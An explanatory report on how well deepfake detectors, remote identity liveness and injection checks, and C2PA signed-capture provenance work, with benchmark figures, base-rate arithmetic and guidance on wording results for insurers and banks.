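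A September 2026 test found a similar drop with newer video generators. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They had an AI model describe each clip, then used the descriptions, and in some cases the clip's first frame, to generate 2,420 matching fakes. They used four commercial generators (Google's Veo 3.1, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6) and three open-source ones (Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Lightricks' LTX 2.3).

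They ran nine published detectors on these clips and on CelebDF++, an older collection of face swaps and animated faces. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a set of manipulated faces published in 2019.

| Detector | What it examines | AUROC on CelebDF++ | AUROC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Sequences of frames | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | Sequences of frames | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| GenD-PE | Single frames | 0.899 | 0.697 |
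| GenD-CLIP | Single frames | 0.852 | 0.542 |
| GenD-DINO | Single frames | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| DFD-HR | Single frames | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| FSFM | Single frames | 0.796 | 0.526 |
| Effort | Single frames | 0.787 | 0.440 |
| ForAda | Single frames | 0.756 | 0.566 |

The best detector on the older collection did no better than guessing on DF26. Results also varied widely between generators. PwTF-DVD scored 0.929 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text, but only 0.267 on Veo 3.1. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated Veo's fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

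Much of the failure came from old training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from HunyuanVideo alone, its AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo, neither of which it had trained on. But it didn't improve on Kling, and retraining on LTX clips instead made the detector slightly worse on average. So it may be hard to predict which new examples will improve a detector.

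People also struggled to spot the fakes. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions in which they judged 30 silent five-second clips from DF26 and two older collections. They recognised 76.0% of DF26's real clips and 52.6% of its fakes, compared with 74.5% of the fakes from CelebDF++. Because they wrongly called only 24.0% of DF26's real clips fake, they were about twice as likely to say "fake" when a clip was fake as when it was real. Shykula and colleagues' description of 52.6% as barely above chance is therefore a little harsh.

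On one type of LTX clip, though, the volunteers flagged only 25.2% of the fakes, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real clips. Three detectors scored between 0.795 and 0.838 on the same type, so they could use traces that people couldn't see. But the volunteers caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5.

DF26 covers a narrow situation. Its clips have no sound, show one speaker and contain no captions or logos, and platform restrictions prevented the commercial generators from supplying official statements. It also tests detectors trained on old face manipulations against fully generated scenes, so its results may be a poor guide to a product whose maker updates it every month.

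### Comparing products, and the trouble with accuracy

A buyer may want to know whether to pay for a detection service, ask a general-purpose AI model or download a free detector. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 such systems in July 2026 on the same 100 images, 79 fakes and 21 real photographs, chosen to be difficult. The fakes included face swaps on real selfies, stills from generated videos, and real photographs edited with a phone's AI tools.

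With that mix, a program that answers "fake" every time is right 79% of the time without looking at a single image. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only when a system does well on both real and fake images. If TP and FN are the numbers of fakes caught and missed, and TN and FP are the numbers of real images cleared and wrongly flagged, then

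MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1. A program that labels every image fake has no true negatives (TN) and no false negatives (FN), so the numerator of the MCC formula is 0, and its MCC is 0 by convention.

| Type of system | Number tested | Median MCC | Median AUROC | Highest MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
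| Commercial detection services | 5 | 0.322 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| General-purpose AI models | 7 | 0.199 | 0.632 | 0.389 |
| Open-source detectors | 24 | 0.062 | 0.566 | 0.289 |

Commercial services did best on the whole, followed by general-purpose models and then open-source detectors. One exception was DRCT, a free detector from academic research, which had an AUROC of 0.866, higher than any of the general-purpose models. The general-purpose model GLM-5.2 had 71% accuracy even though it called all 21 real photographs fake.

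A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most fakes. TruthScan, a commercial service, had an AUROC of 0.923 in the study, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than real images. But an image counted as fake only if its score reached 0.5, and at that threshold TruthScan caught just 35% of the fakes. It raised no false alarms, so a buyer could probably catch more fakes by lowering the threshold, after testing the new setting on their own files.

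The false alarm rates are rough because the test included only 21 real photographs. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and calculated no margins of error. Most of the images were also very small, with 78 of them no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, which puts detectors that need fine detail at a disadvantage. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the collection as a stress test and warn against reading the scores as accuracy in everyday use.

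These results differ sharply from the near-perfect scores that Cozzolino and colleagues reported, perhaps because the test images and training examples were different. Cozzolino and colleagues tested wholly generated pictures, while many of the VendorBench-100 fakes were real photographs with a small false area. A detector built on DINOv3 even had a slightly negative MCC in VendorBench-100, so a good pretrained model evidently doesn't guarantee a good detector.

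### The case for using detectors

A detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. Forgers have no reason to label their fakes, and Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open-source generators will carry no label. Most genuine recordings also lack a signature, including every photograph taken before cameras could sign them. For an anonymous clip from a war zone or a ten-year-old photograph in an insurance file, the pixels may be most of the available evidence.

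Developers can also keep retraining a detector as new generators appear. BitMind, the company where Miyachi and Uys work, does this through a continuous competition. Some participants earn rewards for generating images and videos that fool the current detectors, and others for submitting better detectors. BitMind then builds its product from the winning designs and the new examples.

BitMind tested three versions of its image detector on the same set of fakes from recent generators. AUROC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for January 2026 and 0.902 for April. The video detector's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.936 over the same months. The later versions had trained on other fakes from the same generators, so the comparison shows only how well BitMind catches up with known generators. It doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the detectors' designs may also have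 changed.

A harder test used fakes that participants made more than two months after the April version was finished. The image detector flagged 92.3% of 16,068 images, and the video detector flagged 80.0% of 17,039 videos. These rates are high for material that didn't exist when BitMind trained the detectors. But the collection contained no genuine files, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

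Miyachi and Uys also report weaker results on Deepfake-Eval-2024. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of genuine files, the image detector caught 58% of fakes and the video detector 24%. They were evaluating their own company's product, but they published their testing software and promised to keep the tested version available, so outsiders can check the results.

Young and colleagues speculate, based on Microsoft's own work, that a company's in-house detector could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody has tried to fool it. They say off-the-shelf detectors do much worse. An insurer could reasonably use a 95% accurate detector to find crude fakes among thousands of claims.

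The insurer's hardest case may be a real photograph of a ceiling with a generated water stain. Young and colleagues note that such partial edits are harder to detect, and Deshmukh and colleagues call phone-edited photographs the hardest type in their collection. In another of Miyachi and Uys's tests, BitMind's image detector caught only 41% to 53% of the fakes from four tools that fill in part of a picture. Its AUROC on them was about 0.98 or higher, so it nearly always scored a fake above a genuine image, but many of the fakes still scored below the threshold for being flagged.

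### When people trust the detector

Young and colleagues warn that as a detector improves, people rely on it more, so its remaining errors do more damage. They are especially worried about missed fakes, and expect the failures of the most trusted detectors to be "the most devastating". For example, a claims handler who has seen a detector succeed a thousand times may stop asking for other evidence, so that a forger has to beat only the detector.

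An attacker who can query a detector many times can learn what it misses. In Microsoft's experiments, training the detector on such attacks cut their success rate from 41% to 2%, although Young and colleagues expect this to stop mainly the less sophisticated attackers. They also recommend limiting access to trusted partners, restricting the number of queries and hiding the exact scores. With the scores hidden, honest users too would learn only whether a file was above or below the threshold.

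A detector can mislead people even when its result is correct. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can circulate a synthetic near-copy, then point to the detector's correct result that the copy is fake. Young and colleagues say the only trustworthy protection is a digital signature on the original. When no signature or other mark of origin is available, they see detectors as a last resort, best used by forensic experts who know how the tools fail.

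### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 files, of which 100 are fake. Its detector flags 95% of the fakes (95% sensitivity) and clears 95% of the genuine files (95% specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 fakes, but only 95 of its 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. For each fake it catches, it flags more than 50 honest customers' files, because genuine files far outnumber fakes.

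Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A fake is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely as a genuine file to set off the alarm, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 19, from 1 to 999 up to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. If investigators use the same detector only on a batch of suspicious claims, half of them fake, an alarm raises the odds from even to 19 to 1, and 95% of the alarms are true.

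A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. Suppose the detector in the original example still caught 95 fakes. For half its alarms to be true, it could flag only 95 of the 99,900 genuine files, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The 1% rate that Miyachi and Uys used would produce 999 false alarms. If their Deepfake-Eval-2024 results carried over, the detector would catch 58 of the fakes if they were images and about 24 if they were videos.

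Asking someone to look at every flagged file may not help much. Suppose the reviewers perform like the DF26 volunteers and make their mistakes independently of the detector. Of the 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine files that were flagged, they would judge about 50 of the fakes and about 1,200 of the genuine files to be fake, so only 4% of the files that failed both checks would be fake. The reviewers would do better to look for new information, such as the original file or a plumber's report.

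A clean result is less reassuring than it looks. Only five of the 94,910 cleared files are fake, but 99.9% of the files were genuine to begin with, and the calculation assumes that the detector would catch 95% of whatever fakes arrive. A forger who has found a type of fake that the detector misses will get a clean result nearly every time. The calculation also leaves out replayed clips.

### Wording a result

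A report on a detector result should identify the software, its version and the date of the test, because the next version may produce a different result. It should state the threshold, the error rates on files of similar kind and quality, and the number of files behind each rate. It should also describe what happened to the file before the test, since a copy from a messaging app may have lost the traces that the detector needs.

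The report shouldn't present a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the file is fake. Miyachi and Uys found that on Deepfake-Eval-2024, about 87% of the files their detector scored at about 0.65 were fake. On a large set of face swaps, many of them compressed or shrunk, its scores were badly overconfident. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of real and fake files used to calibrate it.

The claims handler might write this about a flagged clip (the figures are made up): "Version 4.2 of the detector scored this clip above our alarm threshold. In tests on 500 generated and 500 genuine clips of similar quality, it flagged 80% of the generated clips and 2% of the genuine ones. Automatic retouching by the phone could also explain the result. We have asked the customer for the original file and will not reject the claim on this result alone."

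If the detector clears the clip, "authentic" and "verified" are too strong to describe the result. The handler could write: "The detector found no sign of AI generation or editing. In our tests it missed 20% of generated clips. It cannot show whether the clip is old or the scene was staged."

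## Checking that a live video feed comes from a real camera

Many banks and government services open accounts for people they never meet. The applicant photographs an identity document, then looks into a camera while software compares the face with the document and tests whether a living person is present. Criminals attack these checks, commonly by injecting false video, to launder money or borrow it in someone else's name.

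Reliable counts of injection attacks are hard to find. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) quotes growth figures from two companies that sell identity checks. iProov observed a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% rise in 2025. Without the underlying numbers, nobody can tell whether attacks rose from ten or from ten thousand. A vendor that gets better at recognising injection attacks will also report more of them.

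### What a liveness test looks for

Developers of liveness tests have mostly worked on presentation attacks, in which a real camera films a false object. Their software checks the footage for signs of that object, such as the flatness of a photograph, the glow of a screen or the texture of a mask. A passive test only analyses the footage, while an active test also requires the user to do something, such as turn their head.

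An injected video may have none of these marks, because no false object was ever in front of the lens. *What is CEN/TS 18099?* (Zhu, 2026), a guide from the identity company Persona, gives the example of footage of an identity theft victim. The footage passes image analysis because it shows a real face filmed by a real camera.

A liveness test still makes injection harder. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* explains that the forger must get the video into the channel and make it good enough to pass the test. NIST requires remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. But laboratories measure that rate with objects in front of a camera, so it doesn't predict how many injected videos would get through.

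Even on presentation attacks, products differ widely. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 12 passive and six active liveness systems in the 2025 round of its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the minimum standard for catching attacks, compared with three active ones. The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, wrongly rejected under 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

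Earlier phases of the rally tested the other parts of an identity check. Ten of 16 systems met every minimum standard for matching a selfie to a document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Software for spotting forged documents did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of seven systems met the target for rejecting forgeries, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents.

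None of the three phases tested injection. DHS has since extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, September 2026). The document tests use genuine and counterfeit IDs and smartphone images, with error rates measured independently (Singal, *Inside DHS's RIVR*, 2026). A buyer reading future results should check whether the deepfakes were played on a screen in front of the camera or injected, because a product may stop one attack and miss the other.

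### Detecting virtual cameras

A virtual camera is software that other programs treat as a camera. It has harmless uses, such as adding effects to a video call, but it can also carry injected video. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's complaint that Teams, Zoom and Webex let a participant substitute a virtual camera without the others knowing.

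Checking the camera's name catches only careless attackers. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) studied sessions from browser-based identity checks and found that the name revealed virtual camera software in only 734 of 2,812 attacks. They therefore ignored names and tested how the camera behaves. Their software tries to change the camera's settings, such as picture size, then records what the camera reports, what it delivers and how long the change takes. Physical cameras usually need time to adjust, while virtual cameras often respond faster or report changes they haven't made.

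The data also included 30,000 genuine sessions. The researchers, who work for the identity company Verigram, trained three models on 60% of the data and kept 20% for the final test. All three had an AUROC above 0.9, but their error rates at fixed thresholds were less encouraging.

| Attacks missed | Genuine users wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last two rows are also uncertain. A fifth of the attacks is about 562 sessions, so a 1% miss rate means five or six missed attacks, and 0.1% means less than one.

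The mix of devices may have made the task easier. Attacks made up nearly all of the Linux sessions, 35% of the Windows sessions and 4% of the Android sessions. On these counts, a rule based only on the operating system would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The models didn't receive the operating system directly, but cameras respond differently on different systems, so the models could have learned some of that pattern. However, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report noticeably better results with a larger collection of sessions, though they give no figures.

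They recommend using the detector as one layer among several and accepting some missed attacks. Suppose a bank used it this way at the 10% setting to screen 10,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers. The detector would catch 90 attackers and flag about 1,445 honest applicants. Since most flagged applicants would be honest, an alarm would justify another check but hardly a refusal.

A clean result shows only that the camera behaved like the physical cameras in the training data, and even that holds only if nobody tampered with the measurements on the applicant's computer. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues consider such tampering possible but probably not worth the effort. That may be true for someone opening a single account, but a gang could spread the effort over hundreds. The study also excluded injection routes that don't use a virtual camera. When the check fails in any of these ways, the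 session looks normal, and the bank may learn of the fraud only when a loan goes unpaid.

### Attesting the phone and the app

If applicants use the bank's own phone app, the bank can request remote attestation and have the app sign the video together with the bank's nonce. If the attestation and signature are both valid, the bank has evidence that the video came from an unaltered copy of its app on a genuine phone.

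This supports a claim about the camera only if the operating system passes the camera's pictures to the app unchanged, the phone's maker has kept its keys safe, and the report would reveal any tampering with the system. Failures are easy to see when the report is missing or invalid, but hard to see when an attacker uses a stolen key or relays a report from another phone. A phone that films a screen will also pass, as in the insurance example.

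The World Economic Forum found some evidence that checks inside an app help. Its researchers assessed eight camera-injection tools discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Half needed elevated privileges, which on a phone usually means removing the maker's built-in restrictions, and an integrity check can often detect that. Some tools got past checks in a browser, but they generally failed against modern apps that combined integrity checks with live challenges. The researchers didn't try every tool against every commercial product, and they warn that AI progress may have made some of their conclusions outdated.

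In August 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) described an Android toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear as live camera feeds. Banks therefore shouldn't trust a video just because it came from a phone. Selfies and document scans are both at risk, because a bank may accept either assuming the applicant has just taken it. The bank needs evidence about the state of the phone as well as the picture.

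Some honest applicants will have phones that fail attestation. NIST recommends that people who fail fraud checks in an automated session be offered a trusted referee, someone trained to handle difficult cases. Sending these applicants to an ordinary web page instead would let attackers fail attestation on purpose to get the easier route.

### Why browsers and desktop computers give weaker evidence

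A web page reaches the camera through the browser, which gives the page few controls and little information about the rest of the machine. On a desktop computer, the owner can install a virtual camera that programs accept as real, or plug in hardware that behaves like a camera but sends video from another source. Both are harder on a phone because its camera is built in and its operating system is more restrictive.

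ISO/IEC 25456, a draft international standard from April 2025 that builds on CEN's specification for injection attacks, makes a similar comparison. Many kinds of software can imitate a computer's camera or intercept its data. Doing the same on a phone is possible but usually takes more expertise, and may require removing the phone's restrictions. The draft adds that phone apps can use evidence that web pages often can't, such as unprocessed images and motion readings. For example, if an app asks the applicant to bring the phone closer, the motion sensor should register the movement as the face grows larger. An attacker who controls the operating system could fake both the video and the motion readings, but would have to make them match.

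A phone loses much of this advantage when the applicant uses its browser. In the data from Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, 1,066 of the attacks came from browser sessions on Android. A bank that requires a phone but accepts any browser therefore loses the most useful part of the protection.

### Reading signals at the server

The bank's server can observe some facts directly, such as a session's network address and the time when each part of the video arrives. The applicant's device supplies other information, including its model, browser and video format. The fraud team looks for combinations that don't make sense, such as a session that switches cameras halfway through or forty applicants who appear to share one phone.

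The World Economic Forum recommends examining the video as it arrives, after compression. Although compression hides some traces of forgery, it can make the flickering edge of a swapped face easier to see. The Forum also advises recording exactly when each prompt appeared, so that the bank can measure how quickly the person reacted.

These signals can reveal a contradiction or a repeated pattern, but they can't prove that a camera filmed the applicant. They work best against gangs that reuse equipment, but these gangs often make their device and location appear different on each attempt. A first attempt from an unfamiliar phone may show nothing unusual. False alarms are likely because families share tablets and travellers connect through distant networks.

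### Setting unpredictable challenges

The bank can also ask the applicant to do something that an old recording is unlikely to contain, such as turn left and then right or read out an invented word. Other challenges need no deliberate response. The app can flash different colours on the screen, which should appear on the applicant's face, or change the camera's focus and check that the picture changes with it.

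Randomness protects against prepared clips. If the server chooses among *n* equally likely challenges, a clip that answers one of them passes with probability 1/*n*. Over *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*.

If the bank asks for head turns in one of two possible orders, an attacker's prerecorded clip has a 50% chance of matching. The draft standard based on CEN's work suggests more than a hundred orders, which cuts the chance to 1% or less per attempt. But even at 1%, an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so the bank has to limit attempts. It also has to choose the order on its server and keep it secret until the last moment. Otherwise an attacker could prepare a clip for every order and select the right one in time.

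A live face swap is harder to stop by asking the person to move. The attacker performs the requested movement while software replaces their face with the victim's, so the response can be correct whatever the bank asks for. A correct response shows that somebody or something is responding now, but the bank still has to look for delays and visual flaws.

In 2025, many tools still had such flaws. Of the 17 face-swapping tools that the World Economic Forum assessed, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those offered a route into a live check. Only two had special features for difficult lighting, and these worked mainly on still or recorded material. The researchers assessed the face-swapping tools from the tools' own documentation and did not test them directly. They reported that most injection tools struggled to keep time with random prompts. They also expected face swaps to improve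 over the following 12 to 15 months, so a bank should retest its challenges against current tools.

Honest users fail challenges too. A slow connection delays the response, sunlight can make the flashes hard to detect, and some people can't make the requested movement.

### What the standards require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for identity services that US federal agencies use. In the volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. For remote checks that use captured images or video, NIST requires

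- technical controls that increase confidence in a genuine sensor, such as detecting a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a phone without its built-in restrictions;
- analysis of all submitted media for signs of forgery, with documented tests of how often the analysis misses known fakes;
- protected channels for exchanging data;
- in sessions with a live agent, random requests such as passing an object between the face and the camera.

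NIST recommends authenticating the sensor or attesting the device but requires neither. A service could therefore meet the first requirement with virtual-camera detection, even though the Verigram study suggests this is weak evidence by itself. NIST also sets no maximum rate for successful injections comparable to its 7% limit for presentation attacks.

CEN published the European testing specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. Zhu describes three levels, and the testing times below come from the international draft that follows the European specification.

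| Level | Ways of injecting data | Kinds of injected material | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| 2, substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 working days |
| 3, high | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 working days |

A product can thus get a level 1 certificate based on a statement that it meets minimum technical requirements, without evaluators attempting any injection attacks. At the higher levels, evaluators also test the product with genuine users, so that it can't pass by rejecting nearly everyone. The international draft gives 15% as an example of a wrongful rejection rate that is too high. At its most lenient setting, the Verigram detector would wrongly reject just under 15% of genuine users and miss a tenth of attacks.

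Under the draft, evaluators rate each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and other resources it needed. They disregard attacks that rate above the level of the evaluation, so a product may pass even though an expert defeated it. A buyer also can't infer from a pass what share of attacks the product stops, because evaluators look for repeatable weaknesses and don't need a large sample. CEN leaves presentation attacks and the cryptography of secure chips to other tests, so a bank that relies on attestation needs a separate evaluation of it.

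Laboratories are still developing this kind of testing, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories said in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. Buyers may not be asking for it. A critic in Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* says that most procurement forms cover liveness but not virtual cameras.

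The same critic would have applicants present identity data signed by an issuer, such as a government, instead of relying on the camera. The bank could check the signature however the data arrived. It would not have to judge a photograph of a passport, but the issuer would first have to establish who the person was. Zhu notes that Europe's planned digital identity wallets will depend on issuing credentials remotely. An impostor who gets past the issuer's check could present a valid signature to every bank.

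The table sets each check against presentation attacks, injection, and replay by either route.

| Check | Presentation attack | Injection of new or generated video | Replay of a genuine recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive liveness test | Its main purpose, though products vary widely | May catch visible flaws | May spot a screen in front of the camera; little use if the attacker injects the recording |
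| Virtual-camera detection | No help, because the camera is real | Catches some virtual cameras; misses other routes | Helps only if the recording comes through a virtual camera |
| Phone and app attestation | No help, because the phone is working normally | Strong if the operating system is intact and the app signs the video | Blocks an old file under the same conditions, but not a screen in front of the camera |
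| Server-side signals | May reveal repeated attempts | May reveal mismatched data or reused equipment | May reveal a clip or device that the bank has seen before |
| Unpredictable challenge | Stops a still photograph; a person in a mask can respond | Exposes slow or flawed live fakes | Strong if there are many possible challenges and few attempts |

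## Verifying a photo or video signed at capture

A bank running a live check can send a challenge while the applicant is on camera, but an insurer or a picture desk usually receives the file after capture, so the evidence has to come with it. The most prominent format for this evidence comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which describes itself as a joint effort of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals (C2PA, 2025). Phones and websites often label its signed records "Content Credentials".

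### What a C2PA manifest contains

A manifest contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera captured it or that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The signature covers the claim, so if someone changes an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the signed claim.

C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and lets developers add their own. It makes two compulsory, including one that records actions such as creating or editing the file. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, a manifest for newly created content must give a digital source type, which distinguishes a camera picture from the output of an AI model. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone labels its photographs "computational capture".

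The other compulsory assertion is the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to one particular file:

h = H(all bytes outside the exclusion range).

The exclusion range is a set of positions that the hash skips. A manifest stored inside the file has to be in that range, since it can't contain a hash of itself. Manufacturers can also exclude other data, such as the location, so users can remove it later without breaking the signature.

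The signer's certificate should lead back to a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. Since version 2.0 of the specification (January 2024), the certificate has identified the program or device that made the manifest, not a person. Photographers can add an identity assertion, but its reliability depends on the identity scheme they choose.

Certificates expire, so the signing program can request a timestamp from a timestamp authority, a trusted outside service that signs the current time together with a hash of the claim signature. The timestamp shows that the manifest existed by that time. A manifest without a timestamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires, but someone can still add a timestamp before that date.

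Verification does not test whether the assertions are true, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that even a legitimate signer can sign something misleading.

### What happens when someone edits the file

Any edit to the protected bytes changes the hash. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore adds a new manifest for the new version and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". The program validates the old manifest at that point and records the result.

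The verifier can compare only the newest manifest with the file. The pixels of the earlier version are usually gone, so the verifier depends on the editing program to have described the change honestly. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, propose removing that dependence for one common edit, cropping. Their camera divides a picture into blocks and signs each block separately, with a secret key k that it uses for that picture only. For the block x in row i and column j, the signature is

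S_ij = k · H(i ∥ j ∥ x_ij),

where H turns its input into a point on an elliptic curve. A newspaper that crops the picture discards the signatures of the lost blocks and adds up the others to get a single point, S. The public key is pk = k · P, where P is a fixed, public point. The verifier checks that

e(S, P) = Π e(H(i ∥ j ∥ x_ij), pk),

with the product running over the remaining blocks. The function e, known as a pairing, allows the multiplier k to move from one input to the other, so the two sides match if the blocks are the ones the camera signed. The row and column numbers prevent anyone from rearranging blocks, and the one-off key prevents anyone from mixing blocks from two photographs. The camera's permanent key signs pk and the picture's dimensions.

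Nobody has to trust the newspaper, and it doesn't need its own key. But resizing or recompressing the picture still invalidates the signature, and Perazzo and colleagues say that finding an efficient scheme that survives both cropping and compression is an open problem. A genuine crop can also leave out the part of the scene that matters.

### Checking a file in order

C2PA's security documentation classes a checked file as well-formed, valid or trusted. A file is well-formed if software can read it without errors. It is valid if the signature matches and the certificate is in date and unrevoked, and trusted if the certificate also leads to a known trust anchor. For an important decision, a verifier should start from the original file and go through the checks one at a time.

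1. **Hash.** Recompute the file's hash, compare it with the hard binding, and note which bytes the hash skips.
2. **Signature.** Check the claim signature and the assertions that the claim lists. The first step means little without this one, because a forger who changed the picture could also write a new hash.
3. **Signer.** Follow the certificate to the trust list before believing the name on it. Anyone can make a certificate that names a famous camera company.
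4. **Revocation.** Find out whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and from what date. The checking software may not have done so.
5. **Timestamp.** Check the timestamp authority's own certificate, and treat the time as the latest at which the device could have signed.
6. **Assurance level.** Look up the security level in the signer's certificate. It reflects the evidence that the authority had when it issued the certificate, so it can't reveal a later break-in.

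Suppose the tenant photographs the leaking ceiling with a Pixel 10 and uploads the original file to the insurer. The results might look like this.

| Check | Result | What the claims handler learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Match; location data excluded | The protected bytes are unchanged |
| Signature | Valid | The assertions are the ones the signer approved |
| Signer | Pixel Camera, under a Google authority on the trust list | A recognised authority certified the key for this app |
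| Revocation | None as of 5 December | Nobody has reported the key as compromised |
| Timestamp | 3 December 2026, 09:14 | The signature existed by then |
| Assurance level | 2 | The key was in protected hardware when Google certified it |

The record lists a camera capture and no later edits. The handler could write: "The Pixel Camera app signed this photograph no later than 09:14 on 3 December 2026, and the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The app recorded it as a camera picture. This assumes the phone's operating system was intact."

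The handler can't conclude from these checks that the phone belongs to the tenant or that it was in the flat. The checks also don't establish the earliest date the picture could have been taken. An insurer with its own camera app could establish that date by sending the app a nonce to include in a custom assertion.

### How much depends on the signing device

When an ordinary computer program signs a file, the computer's owner may be able to misuse the key without copying it. Young and colleagues explain that most platforms have hardware that prevents key extraction, but offer little protection against an unauthorised program using the keys. They conclude that a conventional offline device, such as a camera, can't provide high-confidence provenance. Capture devices, they conclude, need secure enclaves, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE). They have more confidence in signing at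 a data centre, whose administrators have good reason to run the service honestly.

They still consider offline signing important, because people may need to record events where the internet is unreliable or cut off. But they worry that many weakly protected signatures would also damage trust in the strong ones, so they want certificates to reflect the device's real security and checking tools to show when it is low.

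*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes protected hardware of this kind in Google's Pixel 10. The phone generates each signing key inside a separate security chip, the Titan M2. Before Google's certificate authority certifies the key, the phone sends it a remote attestation report. The authority can use the report to check whether the device is genuine, whether it started an approved version of Android, how recently it received security updates, and which app requested the key. The insurer never contacts the phone and relies on Google to have made these checks.

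The phone also has a clock isolated from Android. It synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. The phone can therefore produce a trusted timestamp when the user presses the shutter, even without a signal.

C2PA gave the Pixel Camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest level it has defined. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on an intact, up-to-date app and operating system. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) showed an AI-generated picture with a valid Pixel Camera credential.

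Google describes the chip, the operating system, the app and the keys, but doesn't mention authenticating data from the image sensor. Lynch and Hanna say Google is working with C2PA on future levels that extend protection deeper into the hardware.

### Authenticating the sensor's data

Jang pointed out that the link between sensor and processor usually carries pixels with no proof of their source. C2PA's threat model mentions an attacker who inserts data into the path to a camera's processor to get a fake signed.

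The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the usual protocol for this link, has published a Camera Security Framework. It developed the framework mainly for cars, where a driving computer has to know that the pictures come from its own cameras. By Jang's account, the sensor and processor first authenticate each other and set up a secure session. The sender then adds a message authentication code (MAC) to the data. A MAC works like a signature, except that both sides use the same secret key. With a frame counter included, the code for frame F_i is

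t_i = MAC(K, i ∥ F_i),

where K is the secret key and i is the frame's number. The processor computes the code again and rejects the frame if the result differs. Someone without K can only guess, and a guess at a b-bit code succeeds with probability 2^−b. The counter deals with replay, because an old frame has a correct code but a number that the processor has already seen.

The framework lets manufacturers attach message authentication codes (MACs), which expose substituted pixels, to individual packets or to whole frames. Simple devices can use a set of algorithms that only authenticates the data, while devices with dedicated hardware can also encrypt it to keep the pictures private.

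MIPI's protection stops at the processor. The insurer receives a finished picture without the codes, which it couldn't check anyway without the secret key. In *Signing Right Away*, Jang proposes extending the protection to the file by having the phone's TEE check the incoming frames before it develops and signs the picture. Extra assertions in the C2PA manifest would record that the sensor had passed authentication, and the time and location would come directly from trusted hardware.

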